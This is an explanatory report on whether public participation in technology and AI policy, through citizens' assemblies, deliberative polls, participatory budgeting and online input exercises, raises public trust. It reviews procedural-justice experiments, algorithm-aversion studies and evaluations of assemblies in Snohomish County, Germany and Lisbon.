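# Does taking part in shaping a technology raise public trust in it?

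## What the exercises are and what trust in a technology means

Public participation in technology policy means inviting people who are neither officials nor specialists to help decide how to develop, use or regulate a technology. Governments have tried it with genetically modified crops, nuclear power and wind farms, and more recently, governments and companies have tried it with artificial intelligence. Organisers argue that ordinary people may spot risks that engineers overlook, and that those who have to live with a technology have a right to some control over it. Very often, they also say that participation will make the public trust the technology more.

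The claim that participation builds trust appears in various forms. Gilman, in *Democratizing AI*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, writes that "people trust processes they understand and influence", but warns that badly designed participation can backfire. The foreword to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) lists stronger public trust among the benefits of involving citizens in policy. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 non-commercial organisations and found that 16 of the organisations recommended participation partly because it should increase public understanding and trust. The people who build AI seem less interested in this benefit. When the same researchers asked 130 AI practitioners why they involve stakeholders, 14%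 picked public trust, while 58% picked understanding stakeholders' needs.

In November 2026, only 33% of US adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies to act in the public's interests, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey, according to *Key finding*, a short Pew Research Center analysis (Ludwig, 2026).

### Four kinds of exercise

Much of the evidence comes from mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their views. The more demanding kind is the citizens' assembly, in which 50 to 200 people usually meet over several days and write joint recommendations. In spring 2026, Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, held a small assembly on the county's own use of AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a public radio report, describes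 it from start to finish. The organisers posted invitations to thousands of residents (15,000, according to the director of the nonprofit that ran the assembly, in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). They picked 29 of the people who replied, so that the group roughly matched the county's population, and paid them $500 each.

Over three weekends the members questioned AI specialists, read a list of AI tools the county already used, acted out scenes such as an emergency call to a machine that was slow to understand, and stuck draft proposals on the walls for others to annotate. On the last day they voted by phone. A proposal needed 80% support to pass, and 35 did. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments failed with 79%. The county council decides what to adopt. It had agreed beforehand to receive the proposals and respond to them,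 but not to carry them out. Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognised the assembly's work in July. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a manual for institutions that want to run an assembly, treats acting on the results as a separate stage of the assembly.

A deliberative poll surveys people before and after a weekend of discussion. According to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, researchers poll a random sample on an issue, then invite its members to gather in one place. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and put the questions they develop there to competing experts and politicians. Researchers then survey them again, as the method's originators, Fishkin and Luskin, explain. Participants don't have to reach agreement or write a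 joint text. The result is a set of figures on how individual opinions changed. Participedia, an online catalogue of such exercises, describes a 2019 example called America in One Room. The organisers flew a sample of registered US voters to a resort in Dallas to discuss the economy, health care, immigration and other issues before a presidential election. The sponsor of a deliberative poll keeps the power to decide what to do. For some recent polls on AI, the sponsor was the technology company Meta.

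Participatory budgeting, which began in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 1989, does not choose participants by lottery. A city sets aside part of its budget, and any resident may propose projects, at meetings or online. Volunteers and city staff remove the unworkable ideas and estimate the cost of the rest. Residents then vote, and the city pays for the winners until the money runs out. Sponsors commonly commit to the result in advance, so participants have more direct power than the members of most assemblies, though over smaller matters. The winning projects tend to be playgrounds and pavements and seldom involve new technology. The format is still useful for studying trust because people can see whether their vote led to spending. However, self-selection weakens the evidence, because the residents who take part already differ from those who stay at home.

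The newest format is the collective-input exercise, a survey, online platform or forum that collects public views on how an AI system should behave. The sponsor, often the company that makes the system, recruits a sample or opens a website to anyone. People answer questions, and on some platforms they also write their own statements and rate other people's. Analysts reduce the replies to a list of widely shared preferences, and the company decides what to do with it. *Going public (2023)*, a study of commercial AI labs, described their approach to participation as piecemeal and found that it gave participants no decision-making power. Governments run similar exercises. According to Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate*, California has been using its Engaged California platform in 2026 to ask residents how government should respond to AI, and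 a smaller representative group is due to deliberate live in a second phase.

Snohomish County has more than 800,000 inhabitants. Even if all 29 members had gone home with complete faith in AI, a survey could not have detected the change in the county's average level of trust. An online platform or a city-wide vote reaches more people, but still a minority. A sponsor who expects a mini-public to earn *public* trust is therefore relying almost entirely on nonparticipants, who must hear about the exercise and then care that it happened.

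### Trust in what

Gilman's sentence is about trust in processes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in a passage that Kallina and colleagues quote, hopes for a technology ecosystem that "earns the trust of the public". The two are easy to conflate, and much of the confusion about participation starts there. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) warn in *Conditional Values* against treating trust in an AI system's competence, in technology companies, in regulators and in scientific experts as interchangeable.

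A person can trust or distrust four things connected with an exercise on AI: the process, the decision that follows, the sponsor, and the technology. Trusting the process means believing that the lottery was honest, the speakers covered both sides, and the facilitators let people talk. The sponsor is the body that commissioned the exercise and receives its results. Trusting the technology means expecting an AI system to do its job reliably and without harming people.

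Survey answers about trust in AI differ depending on whether the question is about the technology itself or a likely sponsor of these exercises, such as government or companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67% between August 2024 and February 2026. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%, according to question-by-question results from Pew Research Center (2026). In Switzerland, the gap between possible sponsors is large. EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne, published a survey with the proposals of a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI. In that survey, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly,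 42% trusted the Swiss authorities and 10% trusted technology companies. When YouGov (2026) asked Americans about the technology itself in February, 58% said they trusted AI not much or not at all, but 63% had used it, so use is a poor measure of trust.

The four can move in different directions in the same person, as they did for one member of the Snohomish assembly. Hillary Moralez arrived deeply worried about AI and hoping, as she told KNKX, to "basically just stop everything". During the assembly she saw a list of the AI services the county already ran, and was frustrated that officials had made so many decisions without asking residents. She had lost trust in the sponsor, or at least had a grievance against it. Yet she praised the respectful tone of the discussions, which counts in favour of the process, and by the third weekend she could see a use for AI in services such as translation,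 a small gain for the technology. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who arrived enthusiastic about AI, left giving more weight to its social effects. Nobody measured these changes with a questionnaire. But if both had been asked a single question about "trust in AI" before and after, their answers would have left out most of what changed, and their opposite shifts on the technology might have cancelled out.

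Someone who trusts a fair process may come to trust the council and then the council's software. Flanders and Nungsari call one version of this the stewardship pathway: people look favourably on AI because they think legitimate institutions can govern it. They also describe a substitution pathway, in which people who distrust human institutions welcome machines as a cleaner alternative, and cite an experiment on content moderation in which distrust of humans increased trust in AI. If both pathways are real, an exercise that restored faith in officials could make some people keener on AI and others less so. They cannot distinguish the two pathways with their own data, from 40,960 respondents in 24 countries. In those data, general optimism about science and technology was clearly the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI. This is only a correlation, but it may mean that opinions of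 AI rest on a fairly broad outlook, which a few days of talk about one policy might not change much.

### How researchers measure the effect

Most studies of participation use one or more of four measures, all of them answers to survey questions.

| Measure | Meaning | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived legitimacy | The belief that those entitled to make a decision made it, and made it fairly | How fair was the way the council reached this decision? |
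| Decision acceptance | Willingness to go along with a decision, including one the person dislikes | How willing are you to accept this decision, even if you would have chosen differently? |
| Political trust | Confidence in political institutions in general | On a scale from 0 to 10, how much do you trust parliament? |
| External efficacy | The belief that institutions respond to people like oneself | Do you agree that public officials care what people like you think? |

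None of these questions mentions a technology, so a study can find improvement on all four without measuring whether anyone trusts AI or nuclear power more than before.

Perceived legitimacy is closest to what an exercise could plausibly affect, since it concerns how the decision was made. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully, and separates it from performance. Abiri argues that social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet still faced a crisis over why a handful of firms should set the rules. By the same reasoning, the public can regard a poor AI system as legitimate, and a well-designed one can lack legitimacy. People who like an outcome also tend to call the process fair, which complicates research. Careful studies therefore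 also record outcome favourability, which is whether the final decision matches what the person wanted, and pay most attention to the people who lost.

Political trust is much harder to shift, because people base it on wars, prices, scandals and party loyalty as well as on what a county does about chatbots. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a poll in which only 27% of Americans trust the federal government.

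The case for participation relies heavily on external efficacy. In its 2023 trust survey, the OECD described a sense of political agency, meaning confidence that one can take part in politics and that one's voice counts, as the strongest driver of trust in government. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show that agency drives trust. People who feel heard may come to trust government, but people who already trust government are also more likely to believe that it hears them. Psychologists have studied in the laboratory why having a say should affect trust at all.

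### Four study designs

The simplest way to look for an effect is to survey participants before and after. Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, reports that after a climate assembly in Westminster, the share of members who trusted the council to act on their recommendations rose from 52% to 73%, and the share who felt the council listened to them rose from 27% to 63%. These large changes may well be real, but the figures alone cannot separate the assembly's effect from that of other events in the same weeks, or from members' wish to be polite to their hosts. Dropouts can also skew the results. The National Civic League, one of the bodies behind the Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI, lists 40 residents as starting work in May on its page *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, but KNKX counted 29 members. If the other 11 dropped out because or while they were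 discontented, a survey on the last day would have made the assembly look better than it was.

A before-and-after comparison also needs participants to answer the same question both times. Kathy Peach of Nesta, a British innovation charity, says that its advisory process on AI in public services "helps build confidence and trust". Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) gives the figures for Magic Notes, an AI tool for social workers. At the start, 13% of participants were satisfied with how social care was delivered, and after discussion 74% thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. The same person could hold both opinions at once, because the first is about social care and the second is about software. Someone unhappy with the service might be especially glad of a new tool.

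A better design, when there are more volunteers than seats, fills the seats by lottery and also surveys the people left out. Both groups volunteered, so self-selection is the same in both, and any difference larger than chance would produce comes from the invitation to take part. However, losing the draw may annoy people and lower their trust, which would make the exercise look more effective than it was. Most assemblies also balance their members by age, sex, district and so on, so some volunteers have better odds than others, and the analyst has to compare volunteers who had similar odds.

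Where random exclusion is impossible, researchers often use difference-in-differences: the change among participants minus the change over the same period in a comparison group. Suppose that trust in a city council rises from 40% to 55% among the members of an assembly. Over the same months it rises from 40% to 48% in a comparison group, perhaps because the council has finally mended the roads. The estimate is

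(55 − 40) − (48 − 40) = 15 − 8 = 7 percentage points.

With only a before-and-after survey, we would have attributed all 15 points to the assembly instead of 7. The estimate of 7 is right only if, without the assembly, the participants would have changed as much as the comparison group did. That is doubtful when only the participants volunteered, since people who volunteer for assemblies may also pay more attention to road repairs. According to Participedia, the organisers of America in One Room used stratified sampling to select both the participants and a control group. Such a group works well for ruling out the effects of events in the news, but less well for ruling out self-selection, unless its members were equally willing to give up a weekend.

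Small assemblies also make changes in trust hard to detect. In an assembly of 29, a change of seven percentage points amounts to two people. If researchers interviewed everyone twice, and each person's two answers correlated at about 0.5, they would need nearly 400 people in each group for a seven-point estimate to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Few assemblies are close to that size, so a single assembly can reveal only a large effect, and finding "no significant change" in one is weak evidence that nothing changed.

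The remaining design, the survey experiment, leaves participants out altogether. Researchers randomly give respondents different descriptions of a decision (one group reads that officials made it alone, another that a citizens' assembly recommended it) and then ask everyone to judge it. Samples can run to thousands, and because the descriptions are assigned at random, the difference in ratings measures their effect. That makes survey experiments the natural way to study nonparticipants. Involve cites a figure about this group from research for a British proposal called the Citizens' White Paper: trust in government rises from 35% to 45% when people know that "people like me" helped to make a policy. That rise depends on people knowing about the involvement. Respondents in a survey experiment have just read about the exercise, but most residents of a real city have not, and those who have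 may have read about it in a newspaper that opposed it.

### More trust, or better-placed trust

Some scholars think a rise in trust is the wrong target. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest. Trusting someone means checking on them less, which saves effort if they deserve it and risks harm if they don't. An exercise that made people trust an unreliable AI system would leave them worse off, since they would check its answers less and be slower to complain. Flanders and Nungsari cite a 2026 paper by Busuioc and Maggetti along these lines, which rejects maximum trust as a goal for governance and favours "calibrated" trust, grounded in accountability and in trustworthiness that institutions have demonstrated. Some of the guidance on participation has the same aim. One benefit that Kallina and colleagues extracted from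 it is that people who see how a system was developed can better judge how far to trust it.

On this view, a fall in trust can be a good result. If the Snohomish members became warier of their county after learning that it used AI in more places than they had thought, they may simply have been better informed. Blanket suspicion is also a mistake on this view, because people who refuse a safe and useful technology miss out on its benefits.

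Judging whether trust is well placed requires a measure of how trustworthy the sponsor or the technology is, independent of what people think of it. When a technology is contested, the parties disagree about exactly this, and sponsors have an interest in deciding that the public's doubts are misplaced. A more modest test is whether people trust a sponsor more when it acts on an exercise's recommendations than when it ignores them. If trust rises equally in both cases, it does not depend on the sponsor's conduct and is hard to call well placed.

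## Laboratory experiments on having a say

In the early 1970s, psychologists began to study why people want a say in decisions, starting with lawsuits. John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, had students imagine or act out disputes that a third party had to settle. They distinguished process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears, from decision control, which is power over the verdict. In an American trial, the parties' lawyers choose the evidence and a judge or jury decides, so the parties have process control without decision control. In the inquisitorial procedure common in Europe, the court also gathers the evidence. Bobocel and Gosse report in *Procedural Justice*, a history of the field, that disputants thought the American procedure fairer, although it gave them no more power over the verdict.

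Later researchers renamed process control "voice", and called the extra satisfaction of people who have it the fair process effect. The effect has held up in many settings. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of the research up to then, lists examples from traffic stops, tax audits and civil courts, and from North America, Europe and Asia. Researchers still disagree about why having a say makes people more satisfied. The answer matters to a company that invites the public to help write rules for its chatbot, because a courteous hearing may be enough if people mainly value being heard, but the company has to give them some influence if that is why they value a say.

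### What the theories predict

Thibaut and Walker argued that people want to put their case because doing so improves their chances of a fair result. If so, having a say should lose its value once it can't alter the decision.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), thought this left too much unexplained. In their group-value model, people read the way an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group, and being heard shows them respect. The model therefore predicts that speaking will raise fairness ratings even when it can't change anything. Lind and Tyler also expected procedures to have more effect on people's loyalty to an authority than on their satisfaction with a single decision, which would depend more on what they got. In this report's terms, a fair procedure should raise political trust more than decision acceptance.

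A simpler theory is that people accept or resent a decision mostly based on whether they got what they wanted, regardless of who made it or how politely they were treated. On this theory, their ratings of the procedure also depend largely on the result.

Two further predictions are less encouraging. The psychologist Robert Folger expected that people who give their views and then see no effect may end up angrier than people who were never asked. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), from surveys and focus groups, that many Americans don't want to be involved at all. They would like government to run without needing their attention, and they push for a say mainly when they suspect politicians of serving their own interests. Such people would find an invitation to take part a chore, and might take it as a sign that something has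 gone wrong.

### Speaking after the decision

Influence and respect usually come together, so an experiment has to separate them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley did this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task and a target for how much of it to complete. One group could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, a second group could give it only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and a third group could not give it at all.

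Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, as Thibaut and Walker would expect. But students who spoke afterwards also rated it fairer than students who never spoke, which a purely practical motive can't easily explain. How much control the students said they felt explained only part of the benefit of speaking. Practical motives and respect therefore both seem to play a part, as Lind and Tyler had proposed.

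A smaller experiment varied influence and respect directly. For the master's thesis *Voice Content*, Menke (1990) had 104 undergraduates react to a simulated performance appraisal and write comments on it. Half had reason to think that comments could affect the result, and half did not. Within each half, the manager treated the employee either considerately or badly. Influence and considerate treatment each raised the students' ratings of the procedure. With only 26 students in each of the four groups, the experiment is weak evidence about which matters more.

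One of Thibaut and Walker's own results is hard to explain if people simply want power. In a 1974 experiment, they and two colleagues asked people to choose among five ways of settling a dispute. The adversarial hearing was the most popular, and direct bargaining, which leaves the decision entirely to the parties, was the least. However, the bargain in that experiment was all or nothing, and MacCoun notes that people with a strong bargaining position or a relationship to protect often prefer to keep the decision for themselves.

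Court studies offer evidence from people with more at stake than students in a laboratory, who lose nothing by calling a procedure fair. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to a short, informal hearing before an arbitrator. The parties could still settle privately beforehand, but the share who did fell from 92% to 45%, and court business slowed down. In surveys, litigants said they wanted a hearing mainly to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning or saving money. Another study that MacCoun reviews pooled cases from federal courts in nine US states, where a litigant who disliked the arbitrator's award could reject it and go to trial. Acceptance was more strongly associated with how fair the litigant thought the hearing had been (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

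These people were arguing about their own car crashes, in their own words, before someone who had to listen. A resident who fills in an online survey about AI has a weaker personal claim and cannot see anyone listening. The court figures also have a weakness, because the litigants rated the hearing's fairness themselves, and a good award may have improved their ratings.

MacCoun concludes from the whole literature that if people respond so strongly to a respectful hearing, authorities can use one to win consent for bad decisions. The students who spoke after the target was fixed are a mild example, because they felt better about the procedure even though they had no influence.

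### When a say makes people angrier

But in experiments in the late 1970s, Folger found that people with a chance to speak sometimes rated their treatment as less fair than people without one did, which became known as the frustration effect. In a 1979 paper, he and three colleagues found the effect when people who had spoken but still received a poor share learned that a peer also thought the share unfair. Menke suggests that people who see that their words make no difference may come to regard the procedure as a "sham".

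But a lack of influence doesn't always produce the frustration effect. In 1985 Tyler and two colleagues found that a chance to speak raised fairness ratings as much among people with little power over the decision as among people with a lot of it. The students in the 1990 experiment were not frustrated either. A plausible reason is that nobody had misled them. They knew before they spoke that the target was final, whereas Folger's subjects had reason to hope.

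Having a say seems by itself to raise people's hopes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) found that people with a voice in a decision become more confident of getting what they want. When both sides of a dispute have a voice, they can't both get what they want, so some people end up with a disappointment they would otherwise have avoided. Companies face a similar problem when they let customers vote on a product. In *Procedural Justice and the Risks of Consumer Voting*, Kim, John and colleagues (2019) report that customers read promises into the invitation that the company never made, such as that it won't suppress the result, and react badly when it breaks them. When the company kept these implied promises, voting made losing less disappointing.

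The same danger may extend to onlookers. In a Belgian survey experiment, *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022), respondents were less supportive when the government ignored a mini-public's advice than when there was no mini-public.

There is less support for the idea that people would rather be left alone. Litigants in New Jersey took up hearings they could have avoided. Neblo and colleagues, in *Who Wants to Deliberate—and Why?* (2010), found that many Americans were willing to discuss policy with their member of Congress, including many who took little part in ordinary politics. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse may still be right about the average planning consultation. How much people want a say probably depends on the subject, how much time it takes, and whether they expect anyone to listen.

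A field trial in Indian garment factories suggests that asking people for their views can help even when the outcome is bad and affects their wages. Workers had just received a disappointing pay rise when researchers chose some of them at random to answer an anonymous survey about their job and supervisor. *Expectations, Wage Hikes, and Worker Voice* reports that the workers chosen for the survey were less likely to leave afterwards. The trial recorded what people did, which is an advantage over a rating scale, but people can stay in a job without trusting their employer.

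### Procedure against outcome

Most laboratory studies recorded whether people got what they wanted but treated it as something to control for. Esaiasson, Persson and two colleagues in Sweden made it their main question in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016), which reports 28 experiments that varied both how a group made a decision and what it decided.

Eighteen of the main experiments used written scenarios. In a typical one, people said whether they supported a ban on religious symbols in their local schools. They then read whether the municipality had imposed the ban, and whether school officials, elected councillors or residents in a referendum had made the choice. The other nine took place in real school classes. The researchers gave each class an average of $290, which the class either donated to Doctors Without Borders or spent on a party. Depending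 on the experiment, students voted directly or left the choice to representatives or an expert. Afterwards everyone used seven-point scales to rate how fair the decision-making had been and how willing they were to accept the decision.

In an earlier paper on this kind of classroom experiment, *Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?* (2012), Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson concluded that personal involvement, in the form of a direct vote, increased perceived legitimacy the most. In the larger collection, however, the effect of getting the preferred result on acceptance was consistently about twice that of the procedure, even when the procedures compared were a direct vote and a decision by someone else.

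The gap can open up even if people care a great deal about fairness. The researchers traced four links:

- *A*, from the actual procedure to how fair people think it was
- *B*, from perceived fairness to acceptance
- *C*, from getting the preferred result to perceived fairness
- *D*, from getting the preferred result straight to acceptance

If the procedure affects acceptance only through perceived fairness, its total effect is *A × B*, where *A* is its effect on perceived fairness and *B* is the effect of perceived fairness on acceptance. The total effect of the result is *(C × B) + D*, where *C* is its effect on perceived fairness and *D* is its direct effect on acceptance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* and *C* are both 0.2, *B* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.1. The procedure then raises acceptance by 0.10 and the result raises it by 0.20. A researcher who measured only *B* would see a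 strong link between fairness and acceptance and might advise governments to improve their procedures. But in this example, half the effect of a favourable result also comes through perceived fairness, because people who win think better of the rules.

Perceived fairness was associated with acceptance in all 27 main experiments. The procedure changed perceived fairness in 19 of them, while a favourable result changed it in 25 and directly raised acceptance in 26. Favourable results may also explain some of the link between perceived fairness and acceptance in the federal courts.

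Some of the failures bear directly on mini-publics. In one classroom experiment, students thought a decision about equally fair whether it was made by elected representatives or by ones drawn by lot. In another, adding a discussion to a direct vote did not make the vote seem fairer. The discussion experiments appear to come from the smaller of two field studies that *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012) also reports. That study had 215 students in 12 classes. Acceptance seldom depended on whether experts or elected representatives decided.

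Results from schoolchildren sharing a party fund are easy to object to, and the money came to only about $13 each in a class of 23. The researchers therefore ran the last experiment on 1,001 Swedish adults, about a ban on begging, then a heated national issue. Respondents rated a local referendum as fairer than a council decision, but the effect on their willingness to accept the outcome was small and not statistically significant. Getting the result they wanted had a large effect. Two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* also found that people were much more willing to accept a decision they had wanted.

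These findings do not contradict Lind and Tyler, who expected a fair procedure to matter mainly for people's long-term attitudes to the authority. Esaiasson and colleagues accept that a fair procedure may build trust over the long term, but their experiments lasted only a lesson or a few minutes and could not have detected this.

Averages may also obscure how the losers react, whose consent a sponsor most needs. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, reviewed 45 samples and found that procedural fairness was more strongly related to people's reactions when the outcome was bad. But it is hard to persuade losers that the process was fair. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and his co-authors found that politicians gained more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, but only if people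 believed the politicians had paid attention, which the losers found hard to do.

### Control over an algorithm

None of the experiments described so far involved a technology that people could trust or distrust. In a separate line of work, researchers, mostly in management and computing, let people alter an algorithm and record whether they then use it.

The best-known example is *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants forecast how well school students had done in a standardised test, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use their own judgement or a statistical model. The researchers told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

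The amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly mattered. In a second experiment, about 70% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, whether by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, compared with 47% when they couldn't. In a third, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more inclined to think the model was better at forecasting than they were. Choosing the model is closer to trust in a technology than anything in the courtroom studies, because people staked money on its reliability. Their trust was also fairly well placed, since the model tended to forecast better than they did.

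In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed, some of which did nothing useful. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. Evidently, a control that does nothing can please people as much as a real one, at least while they have no easy way to check. MacCoun's worry about manipulation therefore applies to software.

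Later studies tested whether it matters which part of the system people control, and their results give only limited support to public participation. Gubaydullina and colleagues (2022) repeated the forecasting experiment and confirmed that people use an algorithm more when they can adjust its results. Letting people influence how the algorithm was set up increased use much less. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, mostly confirmed the benefit of adjusting results. In their study, choosing the type of algorithm also made people more willing to use it, but choosing which information went into it did not. Combining control over the set-up with control over the results had no additional benefit.

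An assembly or a company's public survey offers the second, earlier kind of influence. Participants may recommend what a system should take into account or where a council should use it, but they can't correct its answer when it assesses their own claim for housing benefit. If people view an algorithm more favourably because they can overrule it, an appeals procedure might raise trust in the technology more than a seat in an assembly would. This is an inference from forecasting games, in which players had less at stake than someone claiming housing benefit.

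Groups also like to correct an algorithm's results. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Lee and colleagues had small groups use an algorithm to divide goods among their members. The researchers first explained the algorithm's standard of fairness, but this alone did not make the division seem fairer. Showing people how their stated preferences had led to the result had mixed effects, and some thought the division less fair once they could see how everyone had done. Letting the groups then rearrange the division together consistently raised fairness ratings. Participants said that it let them fit the division to their circumstances, and some came to see that no perfect division existed. However, people who rearrange goods may also end up with goods they prefer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of having control from the effect of getting a better share.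 The Swedish researchers found the same problem in the older literature.

### From adjusting a tool to governing one

Moving a forecast by two percentiles affects only that forecast, whereas governing an algorithm means setting rules that bind other people, including people who disagree, and living with the rules they set. *WeBuildAI: Participatory Framework for Algorithmic Governance* (Lee et al., 2019) describes a project that came closer to this than the laboratory experiments did. It involved a non-profit organisation whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Somebody has to decide which charity gets each donation. The nearest one saves the volunteer time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people.

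Donors, volunteers, charities and the organisation's staff each built a model of how they would choose recipients for donations. They compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty, size and recent donations, and software inferred from their answers how much weight each person gave to each factor. People could also write out their own rules, then pick whichever model represented them better. When a donation came in, every model ranked the possible recipients. A recipient earned more points the higher a model ranked it, and the system recommended those with the most points in total.

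Participants felt that the models represented their views and thought the procedure was fair. The resulting algorithm distributed donations more evenly than the organisation's staff had, without making volunteers travel much further. Building the models made people more aware of how the algorithm worked and revealed inconsistencies in the staff's past decisions.

The project shows that ordinary stakeholders can write the rules of a working algorithm, but it is weak evidence about trust. It had few participants and no comparison group that received the same algorithm without helping to build it. The algorithm also improved distribution, which gave participants a reason to approve of it regardless of their role in building it. The donors and volunteers shared the purpose of feeding people, so they disagreed about mileage and fairness but hardly about whether the service should exist. That question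 is often in dispute when a council or company asks the public about AI.

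## Studies of people who took part in assemblies and deliberative polls

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls often bring together people who disagree about whether a policy should exist. Researchers have surveyed the participants for decades. In 2024 Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs published a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 100 quantitative studies from 1980 to 2020. It covers democratic innovations in general, not only mini-publics such as these assemblies and polls. Värttö, Jäske and colleagues, a Finnish team, cite it in *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public* as evidence that mini-publics affect how participants see political institutions.

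Reviewers disagree about how firm the evidence is. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, a summary of nearly 70 studies written partly to help advocates, says assemblies "reliably increase" their members' knowledge, skills and political efficacy. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2023), a review of 60 studies, examines whether effects on participants last and whether nonparticipants change too, and calls the evidence for most such effects tentative. The reviews could both be right if members go home enthusiastic and the feeling then fades.

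Self-selection is a bigger worry. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Good Council* that most earlier studies used designs that cannot properly account for it. Pooling a hundred studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove any bias they share. A few recent studies have better comparison groups, but their results conflict.

### A day with members of parliament

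The most positive result for trust comes from Germany. *The Impact of Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* (Wappenhans, Clemm and colleagues, 2024) compared 435 people who had met members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, with 2,748 other randomly selected residents of the same six electoral districts. It reports a substantial positive effect on political trust, efficacy and participation. It also reports hints that participants became less receptive to conspiracy theories, especially when several parties attended.

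According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Do Citizens' Assemblies Really Strengthen the Resilience of Democracy?*, the paper studied "constituency days", on which residents spend one day discussing a political topic with their members of parliament. The paper calls these events citizens' assemblies, but they were much shorter than a typical assembly and had a different purpose. Hallo Bundestag's *Embedding Constituency Days in Politics*, the organisers' own account, says that about 25 residents attend each one, and that the politicians mainly listen and have strictly limited speaking time. Participedia adds that the days produce no concrete policy recommendations.

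The German result suggests that people trust politicians more after politicians have spent a day listening to them. This fits the laboratory finding that people value a respectful hearing even when it gives them no influence. The result can't show whether adopting recommendations builds trust, because there were none to adopt.

The day itself may not account for all of the gain. The 435 participants had accepted an invitation, while Disslbacher and colleagues describe the comparison group as only "broadly matched". Surveying people before and after doesn't rule out that those who agree to spend a day on politics were already becoming more interested in it. The participants' responses also weren't independent of one another. They came from only six districts and met the politicians in groups, so a few likeable politicians could have had a large influence on the result.

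Hallo Bundestag makes a special effort to recruit people who are disengaged from politics, and reports that trust grew most among participants who began with little trust or interest. If so, the format reaches the people sponsors most want to reach. But some of that pattern would appear even if the day had no effect. People's survey answers vary a little from week to week, so a group selected for low scores will include some who happened to answer on a bad day, and its average will tend to rise the next time (regression to the mean). To allow for this, researchers would have to compare distrustful participants with equally distrustful people who did not take part.

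### Lisbon's changing result

Lisbon's city government runs an assembly whose participants it selects at random. Researchers used the city's lottery as a natural experiment, comparing participants with other people and with their own earlier answers. An early draft, *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, reports that two full days in the assembly raised external efficacy and political knowledge, but reports no evidence of an effect on institutional trust. A later preprint, *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies*, includes institutional trust among the outcomes that rose. The journal version, which *Political Science Research and Methods* has conditionally accepted, again reports a rise in trust but now attributes the finding to exploratory research.

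The researchers' summaries don't say why the result changed. The likeliest reason is more data, since the later versions cover two editions of the assembly. A single edition may have been too small to reveal a modest effect. Suppose that in one edition the estimated gain in trust was 1.5 times its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance might have thrown it off. That falls short of the 1.96 that researchers normally require. If a second edition of the same size gave the same estimate, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √2 and the ratio would rise to

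1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1,

which passes. The assembly would have had the same effect all along.

The word "exploratory" is a reason to hold back a little. It usually means that researchers looked at a result without having committed themselves beforehand to testing it. The Lisbon summaries mention six outcomes: knowledge of the issue, its importance to people, external efficacy, internal efficacy (the belief in one's own political competence), trust, and understanding of how hard collective decisions are. If the assembly affected none of them, and the six tests were independent of one another, the probability of at least one false positive would be

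1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

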